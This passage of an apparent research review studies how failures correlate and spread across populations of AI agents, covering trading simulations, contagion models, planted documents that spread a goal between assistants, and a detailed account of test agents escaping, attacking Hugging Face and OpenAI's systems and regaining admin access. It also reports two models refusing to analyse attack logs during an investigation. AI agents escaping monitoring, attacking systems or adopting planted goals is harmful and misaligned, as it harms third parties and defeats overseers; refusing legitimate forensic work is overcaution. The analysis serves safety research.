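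Jo and colleagues point out that such a baseline depends on which people are chosen. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students said the United States, while the models spread their answers over several other countries. Answers from people all over the world would have varied far more than the students' did. For AI agents at work, the relevant comparison is with the staff they would replace, together with whoever checks that staff's work. None of the studies above ran such a test, but a hospital group could give the same 200 ordering tasks to 100 pharmacists and to 100 agents running on a realistic mix of models, and count how many in each group fail on each task.

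### Language models that trade

Agents take actions as well as answer questions, and similar actions can be harmless or even useful. For example, if every trader sees that a share is underpriced and buys it, the price quickly rises towards its proper value.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to find out when similarity helps. The market runs for 100 rounds and has a single asset, whose true value starts at $100, rises to $120 after a third of the rounds, and falls to $90 after two thirds. Some traders are language models, which are given the price, its recent history, their own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the true value. The rest buy and sell at random. The price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand.

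As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and true value was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded on it more forcefully. However, the language models also made the market's worst moments more unstable.

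The researchers then gave every language model the same eight misleading comments in each round, which claimed that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. The price now strayed further from the true value as language models made up more of the market. When they made up the whole market, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of their orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, so most of Sonnet's orders made the error worse.

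This is good evidence that the same similarity can steady or destabilise a market, depending on what the agents read. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because the comments amounted to instructions and every agent received all of them. The experiment also compared the agents with random traders, who ignore comments, so it doesn't show whether human investors would have done better. Each simulation used only one kind of language model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would be safer. Ross and colleagues argue from their equations that mixing models can remove only the errors that come from a shared design, not those from a shared source of information.

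Their claim about capability rests on a separate test, in which seven models each responded to 64 market situations. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared the remainders. A remainder isn't always a mistake, since it can include a sensible response to recent price movements. More capable models, as measured by general benchmarks, had more similar remainders. Differences in capability accounted for about half of the variation in similarity between pairs, while sharing a provider made no clear difference.

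The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below about 0.010. By the formula for the effective number, a large number of such models is equivalent to about two independent ones. The link with capability is less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and one unusual model would affect six of the pairs. But it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors.

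Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, used newer models and started from their individual decisions. They told each model that it held 300 shares, showed it recent prices, and sometimes added false news. Some of the false news came from hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model decided to sell.

| False news | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
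|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report that the US financial regulator is investigating the company | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Company press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account (2013), with a name removed | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

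A single correlation would be a poor measure of how alike these models are. They behaved identically on the press release, so mixing them would have made no difference there, but very differently on the Eli Lilly tweet. Without any news, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it had already lost money, and Gemini sometimes bought. Luna was cautious about the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report because they were unconfirmed, so a mixed group would have included some models that sold and some that were sceptical.

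Tests with old hoaxes can also make models look more careful than they are. When the Associated Press tweet kept its original mention of Barack Obama, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and identified the 2013 hack in many of its replies. It had probably learned about the event in training, which would not protect it from a new hoax.

Wang and Saxena next used the buying and selling probabilities they had measured to simulate an hour of trading in one stock. Each simulated agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the invented report of an investigation lowered the price by 0.1%. The report caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used.

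Timing explains much of this. Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, and each sells its whole holding at once, within about four minutes of the news. A single seller who spread the same number of shares over ten minutes would lower the price by only 2.6%. Agents can also worsen a crash that they didn't start. In a simulation of a large sale like the one behind the Flash Crash, the price fell by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model tends to sell when prices fall.

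These agents share a trigger and a market but never exchange messages. Both effects disappeared in the simulation when Wang and Saxena applied the sceptics' remedy, adding either ordinary code that froze orders after a sudden fall or fixed limits on each agent's position and losses. The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline. Wang and Saxena also inspected seven published trading-agent programs and found that none enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. Those programs are research prototypes that can't place real orders, so companies may add such limits before using them.

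The simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock, and Wang and Saxena assumed that all the agents held the stock and nearly all read the headline. A few hundred small investors would have little effect on a large stock. The simulation therefore shows how many similar agents a market of a given size can absorb, but not how many real agents hold the same stock or read the same news.

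### Correlation in real use

None of the measurements so far comes from agents in ordinary commercial use. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no studies of the combined effect of large numbers of agents on a market. Tieman and Markou's work covers models' answers, and they describe extending it to agents' actions and tool use as an important next test. Memory, tools and messages from other agents could make agents on the same model behave differently, or make agents on different models behave alike.

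The attack on Hugging Face is the best record of many agents each deciding whether to take the same action. But nearly all of the agents were copies of one model and had read the same message board, so the attack can't show whether different models fail together.

Brokers may already have suitable data. By September 2026 Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade, according to Wang and Saxena. A broker could count how many of these accounts sell a given stock in each minute, and do the same for people with similar holdings, which would supply the human baseline as well. It would not need to compare accounts in pairs. Rearranging the formula for the standard deviation gives the average correlation directly from the counts:

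*r* = (variance of the count / (*np*(1 − *p*)) − 1) / (*n* − 1).

If 1,000 hospital agents together averaged ten failures a day with a standard deviation of ten, the average correlation between two agents' failures would be about 0.009.

A correlation measured in quiet periods could be badly misleading. In country A, where a shared trigger disables all 1,000 agents on one day in 1,000, a whole year has a 69% chance of passing without such a day. In such a year, an observer would record about nine failures a day and a correlation close to zero. The trading models behaved differently from one another in a calm market but identically after the fake press release. Researchers therefore need to measure correlation under stress, for example by giving test copies of many companies' agents the same false report or the same sudden shortage, though these tests can cover only the triggers that somebody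 thinks of.

Measurements also go out of date when companies release new models. Parikh compared two versions of DeepSeek's V3 that share an underlying model but differ in later training. Their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Such an update could make a model's errors more or less like those of its rivals, and it can reach every agent that runs on the model at nearly the same time. A useful series of measurements would repeat the same tests after each major release and record how many agents coped with each trigger as well as how many failed.

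## Whether a failure stays contained in a large population

A large failure can happen in two ways. A shared trigger can cause failures everywhere at once, which is covered under error correlation, or agents can pass an error to one another, which is covered under containment.

Containing failures also differs from making them rarer. Suppose 100 failures start in a year and 80 spread to most of the population. Halving the number that start still leaves 40 large failures, while barriers that stop every failure after a few agents leave none, although 100 still start. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, argues on these grounds that agents that rarely misbehave by themselves can still be dangerous as a population if they readily pick up one another's misbehaviour.

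### The threshold at one

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R. For agents, it is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes a failure:

R = contacts × chance of adoption and onward passing.

R is the average number of agents to which one affected agent passes a failure. It equals the number of other agents that the affected agent reaches before something corrects it, multiplied by the probability that each of them takes up the failure in a form that it can pass on. If an affected agent reaches ten others, R is 0.5 when that probability is 5% and 2 when it is 20%.

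When R is below 1, each generation of affected agents tends to be smaller than the last. Counting the seed, which is the first agent to fail, the average number affected is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

This is 2 agents when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9, whether the population has a thousand members or a million.

When R is above 1, a failure can grow until it runs short of unaffected agents, but it may still die out by luck. Suppose R is 2 and the number of agents that each affected agent passes the failure to follows a Poisson distribution, which arises when there are many contacts and each has a small, independent chance. The seed then passes it to nobody with probability e^(−2), or about 14%. The failure can also die out later, if every chain that the seed starts comes to an end. The probability *q* that it dies out at some point satisfies

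*q* = e^(−R(1 − *q*)),

which gives about 20% when R is 2. If the failure takes off in a large population where any agent may meet any other, a share *z* of the agents is eventually affected. An agent escapes only if no affected agent passes the failure to it, which has probability e^(−R*z*), so

*z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*).

When R is 2, *z* is about 80%.

| R | Seeds that die out | Share of agents reached by the others |
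|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All, after 10 agents on average | – |
| 1.1 | 82% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% |

Small changes matter most when R is close to 1. In a population of a million agents, a failure affects ten agents on average when R is 0.9. Raising R to 1.1 takes less than a quarter more contacts, but a failure can then occasionally affect about 180,000 agents. A run of contained failures is also weak evidence that R is below 1, because even when R is 1.1, ten failures in a row will all die out about 14% of the time.

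### Heavy spreaders and shared boards

Suppose R is still 2 on average, but one agent in ten passes a failure to 20 others on average while the rest pass it to nobody. About 92% of seeds then die out, instead of 20%. If the heavy spreaders are no more likely than other agents to pick up a failure, the seeds that do take off still reach about 80% of the population. A population would have about a 19% chance of going through 20 failures without a large one. But if operators could identify the heavy spreaders, protecting that tenth of the agents would stop the spread.

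When every agent reads the same board, each post reaches more agents as the population grows. If each reader has a 1% chance of taking up a failure from a post and posting about it in turn, each such post leads to an average of one more with 100 readers (R = 1) and ten more with 1,000 (R = 10). A board could therefore look harmless in a small test and be well above the threshold of R = 1 in use, even though no agent had become more susceptible.

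A board also makes it harder to distinguish spread from a shared trigger, because after the first post every reader sees the same thing. Over 90% of the agents active on the Hugging Face attackers' board joined quickly, but that isn't the chance of adoption per contact, since each agent could read many posts by many others. An advantage of a board is that an operator who finds it can cut all the contacts at once.

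### Agents that inherit unsafe work

To estimate R, we need to know how readily agents adopt one another's failures. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical privacy and software release. Each model faced every scenario in three versions, which gave it a legitimate task, a direct request to do something harmful, or another agent's unfinished unsafe work to continue. The table shows how often four models carried out the harmful action.

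| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that refuses most harmful requests may still finish a harmful job that another agent seems to have started. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out 80% of the direct requests but completed more than half of the jobs that another agent seemed to have started. Tests that use only direct requests could therefore overstate how well a population contains failures.

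The experiment measured only whether an agent did harm, and no agent could pass anything on. If these percentages were instead the chance that an agent adopts the behavior and passes it on, R would exceed 1 for the most resistant model once an affected agent reached three others, and for the least resistant once it reached two. Wu and colleagues state that their results don't establish how often such failures start naturally or that a cascade could sustain itself. They generated the unsafe work using a model whose safeguards they had weakened, and presented it as the tested agent's own history, which may carry more authority than a message from a stranger.

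The low rates on legitimate tasks are also only weakly reassuring, because each is based on 20 runs. Wu and colleagues calculate that seeing no failures in 20 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

### Simulated populations

*Agent Smith* (2024) described a simulated population of up to a million agents that met in random pairs. A single planted image, which made agents ignore their safety rules, spread through the population exponentially fast. This showed that a failure could spread this way among the models of the time, but it provides little evidence about how likely newer models are to pick one up from another agent.

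*SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (September 2026) used newer models to simulate groups of people whose assistants could not message one another but read and wrote documents that the people exchanged. In groups of 30 assistants, three of which received a planted document, the planted goal reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% on Kimi K2.6, and 90% to 100% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The longest chains of transmission had eight steps. Each assistant affected early on passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, R, later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out.

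When a tenth of the population receives the seed, the formula for the share affected is *z* = 1 − 0.9e^(−R*z*), which gives 57% for an R of 1.3 and 85% for an R of 2.1. The observed shares, 60% to 100%, are somewhat higher. One likely reason is that documents stay in circulation. In one run, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections.

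The researchers also measured the two factors in R separately. In the main test, which used groups of 3 to 12, an unaffected assistant that opened an affected document took up the goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of the documents that unaffected assistants opened were affected. Infrequent contact with affected documents limited the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. In the groups of 30, the number of affected assistants rose by about one every two time steps instead of growing exponentially.

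Spreading was uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the goal to nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance alone would produce part of this unevenness. Over a finished outbreak, affected agents have passed the failure to slightly fewer than one other on average. If all of them had been equally likely to pass it on, with an average of 0.9, about 41% would still have passed it to nobody, and the top fifth would have caused about 53% of the transmissions. So these groups did contain some heavy spreaders, but far less extreme ones than in the example above.

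All of these results come from a deliberate attack, in which the researchers optimised the planted content separately for each model and helped it stay intact as it travelled. They needed about 4,000 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, but warn against treating that as immunity. Nobody optimises an accidental error or helps it spread, so the study is good evidence that a determined attacker can push R above 1 in a small group, but weak evidence about errors that agents make by themselves.

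### The price of isolating agents

Cutting contacts lowers R, but agents also use contacts to check their answers. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) modelled this trade-off for 32 agents. Each agent adopts the majority answer among its own and its neighbours'. If every answer has an independent 65% chance of being right, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

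Each neighbour is also someone to mislead. In their example, an affected agent exposes each neighbour to its error 0.12 times on average before it corrects itself, so

R = 0.12 × number of neighbours × chance of adoption.

If the chance of adoption is one third, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and stays below 1 up to 24, so a network in that range is both accurate and contained. If the chance is two thirds, R is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network of these agents can be both.

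Niu and colleagues then simulated the spread 21,000 times and counted an outbreak whenever at least 7 of the 32 agents took up the error. With so few agents, outbreaks became more common only gradually as R passed the threshold of 1. They followed 4.6% of seeds when R was 0.64, 19.6% when it was 1.2 and 58% when it was 2.4. The Poisson formula predicts 88% for the last case. The simulated rate is probably lower because agents stay affected for different lengths of time, so some spread the error more than others, and this variation makes a failure more likely to die out.

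The trade-off depends on whether an agent sends more messages in total when it gains a neighbour. R rises if the agent sends the new neighbour as many messages as it sends each of the others, but stays the same if it divides a fixed number of messages among all of them. A company that wants to limit contagion therefore has to count messages as well as links.

The model's weakest assumption is that agents' errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the earlier formula implies that any number of neighbours is worth at most two independent opinions. Adding links might then never get the agents to the 90% target, but each link would still carry the same risk of spreading errors.

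Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of Grok 4.3. With two, four and five neighbours, a planted false claim passed from the seed to 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 agents on average. These averages fit the model, but the test's design largely determined them. The instructions told each agent how reliable its own source and the false claim were, and the agents always followed the more reliable one. Two of the six sources were less reliable than the claim, so a third of the exposed agents adopted it. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measured whether Grok follows instructions, not how often agents believe one another's mistakes.

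### How far the comparison with disease holds

Agents often reword what they pass on, whereas a virus copies itself almost exactly. Suppose R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent spreads the failure, starts at 2. If each rewording cuts the chance of adoption by a fifth, R falls to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and then 0.82. The failure would affect about 22 agents on average before it stopped spreading, even in a population of a million.

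*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decay by planting ideas and instructions in chains of up to ten handovers between agents. Many of the planted ideologies faded. By the later handovers, for example, a message about American dominance had become a remark about the computers the agents ran on. But the weakened messages often kept spreading as fast as before, so rewording reduced the harm more than it reduced R. The researchers also found messages that survived nearly unchanged, though many promising candidates failed over longer chains.

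Wu and colleagues' results suggest that incomplete messages are less likely to lead to harm. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm in 60 runs when it received only part of the unsafe work, but did harm in 85% of runs when it received all of it. It also never completed the task safely in those 60 runs, so the lack of harm reflects inaction and isn't evidence of resistance.

The chance of adoption in R already accounts for the sceptics' point that agents can refuse. If a share *s* of agents always refuses and meets the others at random, R falls to R(1 − *s*), so the failure stays contained when *s* exceeds 1 − 1/R. This threshold is half of the agents when R is 2, and between 23% and 52% for the R values measured in the groups of 30 assistants. A population with several models could reach these shares if some of the models were immune.

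Papadopoulos and colleagues found large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the instructions they tested, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideologies spread less well than harmless ones. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and some warned agents persuaded affected ones to drop the message. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Two of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the other two did the research in its fellowship programme. The code is public, so other groups can check the results.

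This is the sceptics' best evidence on containment, but it applies mainly to messages that ask agents to do something odd, such as rewriting their own instructions and recruiting others. An ordinary error gives an agent much less reason to refuse. In the glove story, the supplier's agent receives a large order from a regular customer, and a warning about suspicious ideas wouldn't help it notice that the demand isn't real.

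Contacts also change as a failure spreads. In the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. Their attempts to spread messages through a simulated social feed mostly failed, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and other posts diluted the content. They also found several attempts at spread on Moltbook, but none was very successful. *MoltNet* (2026) covers a month of posts by 148,000 agents on the same site. Hostile early posts made later replies in a thread more hostile, but the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually disengaged, which ended the contact.

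Unlike viruses, agents can also seek out new contacts, as the attackers of Hugging Face did when they recruited one another. A formula with a fixed number of contacts may therefore underestimate the spread of failures that give agents a reason to seek help. Contacts also change during an epidemic, because people stay at home, so epidemiologists re-estimate R as it changes. The comparison with disease is sound for organising measurements, but an R measured in one set-up is a poor forecast for another, and an R measured in the first hours of a failure is a poor forecast for the hours that follow.

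### What large simulations can show

The experiments with 2026 models are small, with at most 30 agents per group in the study of shared documents. When R is 2, a failure reaches 30 agents in about five generations but needs about 20 to reach a million, so a small simulation can't show whether a message would survive that many generations.

Much larger simulations exist for other purposes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, which simulated the work, travel and spending of over 10,000 agents, and OASIS, which supports up to a million. But not all agents in OASIS are active all the time, and not every action involves a language model, so the simulation contains fewer model decisions than one would expect from a million agents.

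Researchers can save money by replacing each language model with a simple formula that imitates its choices. To test when this works, Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, fitted such formulas to a few hundred to a few thousand model decisions and compared the results with several published simulations. When all agents react to the same information, such as one feed or an inflation rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* as the number of agents *N* grows. When agents react to their neighbours, the error may not shrink and can even grow.

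Suppose, for example, that a population consists of ten equal communities with no contact between them, and R is 0.5 in nine of them and 3 in the tenth. The average is 0.75, so a simulation built from average agents would predict that every failure stays small. But a failure that starts in the tenth community would usually spread to 94% of it. Stand-ins that need little compute are thus most trustworthy for failures that spread through a board everyone reads, and least trustworthy for failures that pass from neighbour to neighbour.

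Itkin also recommends checking whether a result would appear without any intelligent behaviour. One simulated economy seemed to reproduce a known relation between unemployment and output, but he found that the relation followed from the simulation's accounting, whatever the households decided. This check would have raised a similar doubt about the result from the six copies of Grok 4.3, since a simple rule that picks the more reliable source gives the same result.

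### A decisive simulation

A simulation that both camps should take seriously would need several thousand agents, running on the mix of models that companies use and with their usual tools, limits and human checks. Leaving out the checks would let sceptics dismiss any outbreak, and using only one model would leave out the refusals that come from having different models. Researchers should run the simulation with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents to see how the result changes with size. If R, the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect, is below 1, the number of agents affected should stay about the same as the population grows. If R is above 1, the share of agents affected by the failures that spread widely should stay about the same. If that share rises, something like a shared board is probably giving each agent more contacts as the population grows.

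The seeds should be failures that occur naturally. The simplest way to get them is to let the agents do ordinary work and wait for errors, but this would be slow if errors are rare. The researchers could instead collect real failures from companies' logs and replay them, as Wu and colleagues suggest for single agents. They should replay a random sample, because choosing the most dramatic failures would overstate R.

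Contacts between agents should be based on records of which agents exchange messages and files at work, including the few that reach many others. Agents should also be free to find new contacts or drop old ones. To measure R directly, researchers would have to log what each agent read and what it did next. Each run also needs a control run with the same seeds and tasks but no contact between agents, which would show how many of the failures come from a shared trigger.

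The agents in the twin must be as busy as the interacting agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), groups of eight copies of one model talked for 30 rounds, then answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the conversation. Their answers had shifted more than those of idle copies. But about three quarters of this extra shift also appeared in copies that had spent the same effort writing alone, so a comparison with only idle copies would have overstated the effect of interaction.

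Zheng and colleagues also count each interacting population as one observation, so a run with 10,000 agents is a single test of containment. If 100 runs with one seed each produced no large outbreak, the probability of an outbreak could still be as high as 3% per seed, by the rule of three. According to Itkin, one run with a thousand agents costs up to tens of dollars and takes up to tens of hours. A large developer could easily afford 100 runs with 10,000 agents, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars if the cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, or considerably more if the agents use tools for long tasks.

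The last requirement is a prediction that can be checked in the field. Before a company connects its agents, the researchers would publish the R that their simulation predicts for those agents. The company would then record how many agents each failure affects. Contained failures affect 1/(1 − R) agents on average, so if 200 failures affect 800 agents in total, the estimated R is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. If all agents are equally likely to spread a failure, the 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.80. A simulation that predicted 0.3 would fail this test, even if no large outbreak had occurred.

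This check requires the company to know which failures belong to the same chain. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) proposes a method for Moltbook that treats posts sharing a phrase of two to five words as one cascade and the earliest post as its seed. It also measures whether agents are more likely to adopt a phrase after repeated exposure, which the simple formula for R leaves out. But two copies of one model may write the same phrase without reading each other's posts, so the method could count a shared habit as spread. Records of what each agent read would avoid this problem inside a company. Nobody keeps such records across companies, so a simulation that passed the check in one firm would still be untested for failures that spread between firms.

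## How long recovery takes

How much harm a failure does also depends on how long it lasts. Published recovery times for AI agents range from a few seconds to several weeks, largely because they measure different things.

Recovery has five parts, which the glove orders illustrate. A stock check in week 11 reveals the surplus, ten weeks after the first odd order (noticing). A pharmacist works out that the two hospitals' agents are reacting to each other (finding the cause) and corrects an order by hand (stopping the failure). Orders return to normal in week 12 (restoring function). Staff then count the surplus gloves and ask whether other customers went short (establishing the damage). Noticing took ten of the eleven weeks, so measuring recovery from when somebody noticed would give a time of one week.

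The parts of recovery can overlap or happen in a different sequence. The pharmacist, for example, could correct the order without knowing why it was so large. Working out what was damaged often continues after service resumes, but nobody can be sure that everything works again until that is finished.

### Recovery in the laboratory

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts an old engineering measure, mean time to recovery, to groups of AI agents. Its test system runs three steps in sequence. The first looks up news articles and scores how well the best match fits a query. The second flags a fault if the score is below 0.6, or occasionally at random. The third applies one of four remedies. Over 200 runs, the median recovery took 6.2 seconds, and one run in ten took more than 10.7 seconds.

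Retrying a tool took a median of 4.5 seconds, and simulated human approval took 12.2 seconds. Or's experiment simulated the time for every decision and remedy, so the results largely reflect the delays Or chose. The formal definition also measures recovery time from when the system detects a fault, and it counts the workflow as recovered once the remedy has run, even if the next answer is wrong.

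Or also derives a reliability ratio from the recovery time and the average time between faults, which was 6.73 seconds:

1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077.

The paper interprets this as about 8% of running time spent on repair. The standard formula for availability, the share of time that a system works, gives a very different picture:

uptime / (uptime + repair time) = 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 0.52.

By this formula, the workflow was under repair 48% of the time. The paper proves that its ratio of 0.077 is a lower bound on availability, so the workflow was working at least 7.7% of the time. The true figure may be close to that bound, because the standard formula needs the time from one recovery to the next fault, while the paper's procedure uses the intervals between faults, which may include the repair. If they do, the workflow was working for only about half a second in every 6.73 seconds and was under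 repair 92% of the time.

In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2026) timed recovery from crashes. They split a collection of questions and answers among eight agents connected in a ring. Every two minutes, software killed three of the agents, which later rejoined. With A2A, the fastest of four standard protocols for messages between agents, the system stabilised 8.0 seconds after the crash. A program that chose protocols to suit the task cut this to 6.6 seconds.

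This recovery time is measured from the fault, so it includes the time taken to detect it. Software can easily detect a dead connection, but an agent that places absurd orders stays connected, which makes the fault harder to detect. The system also didn't always recover fully once it stabilised. In the minute after that, agents using A2A found 99% as many answers as before the crash, while those using the other three protocols found 92%, 87% and 81%.

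Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in an apple-harvesting game. Apples grow back faster when more remain on a tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good. The researchers removed apples at random up to three times per game, and a program harvested greedily throughout. People kept the orchard going, and they scored well even when they couldn't talk. The GPT-4 groups did better when they could communicate, but usually exhausted the orchard. The researchers therefore ran a game four times as long with people only, who still had about 60% of the trees on average.

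This study reports a resilience score instead of a recovery time. The score compares every group with the same baseline, so a group that manages trees badly even without shocks also scores low. GPT-4 was already an old model by then, and newer ones may do better. Still, the game shows that recovery may never happen, because the orchard can't regrow once the last tree is gone. An average recovery time leaves out this possibility.

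| Part of recovery | Or | Du and colleagues | Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An automatic check against a threshold | Included, for crashes only | Not timed |
| Finding the cause | Only the choice of a remedy | Not covered | Not covered |
| Stopping the failure | A remedy with a simulated delay | Killed agents rejoin | The greedy program never stops |
| Restoring function | Assumed once the remedy has run | Timed, with a check on answers | Scored, but not timed |
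| Establishing the damage | Not covered | Not covered | Counts of apples and trees |

In all three experiments, the researchers knew what the fault was, and one team controlled the whole system. Agents from many companies have no common operator who can see or restart them all. People would first have to recognise that something was wrong, then agree on whose agents were responsible. The laboratory figures measure how quickly software can reconnect or retry, but they leave out the parts of recovery that took longest in the attack on Hugging Face.

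### The Hugging Face attack

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents using a shared service as a message board. They let the run continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents are posting messages again, about 63 hours after the rebuild |
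| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more copy from the family of models that drove the attack |
| Late September | OpenAI is still reviewing its logs for other incidents |

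The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Eight days and seven hours later, an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to the agents. Without that alert, the delay could have been longer. OpenAI then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had replaced after the attack on its servers, so finding the cause depended on comparing the two companies' records.

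Hugging Face noticed much sooner, but public accounts differ on when. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on the 11th. But its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, says the detection was "earlier this week", which suggests the 13th or later. During the investigation, two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the logs because of the real attack commands in them, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

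OpenAI's alert on 27 June shows that staff can notice a problem early and still not stop it. Staff saw the message board and correctly linked it to the benchmark, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run wasn't required. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand the board's significance when they rebuilt the service a week later. After the alert on 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines that ran the shared service.

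The attack lasted about two and a half days, but that is also a poor measure of how fast people can stop such a group. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity partly to the agents lacking useful findings and partly to many runs having ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. Agents that a company keeps running all year would have no such time limit.

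Agents can also leave things behind that outlast them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Stopping every agent involved in the first attack would not have prevented this, because the key still worked.

Determining the extent of the damage has taken longest. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that by late July Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers, and said they had reached no customer content except benchmark solutions in five datasets. The search for other victims of OpenAI's agents went on much longer. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 28 September Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts to hack the country's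 national archives in May and June. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and at least 80 other incidents (Grande 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to an NBC News report relayed by SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If that is true, most of the known incidents were still not public four months after the attack.

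OpenAI has probably become better at noticing when its agents escape. The company replayed the recorded attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test, since the designers knew what to look for. A real case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged an agent that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results cover only noticing, and both come from a company that can read all its agents' reasoning, which a hospital can't do with its supplier's agent.

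### Failures that outlast their cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes large computer systems that keep failing after the original disturbance is gone, when engineers would usually expect them to recover. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there.

Suppose hospitals' agents send a supplier 80 requests a second, and the supplier's service can answer 100. An agent that gets no answer within ten seconds abandons its request and sends it once more. The service doesn't detect that the first copy was abandoned, so it processes both copies in the order they arrived.

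If the service stops for five seconds, 400 requests pile up. All the agents get answers within ten seconds, so none resends its request, and the service clears the backlog in 20 seconds.

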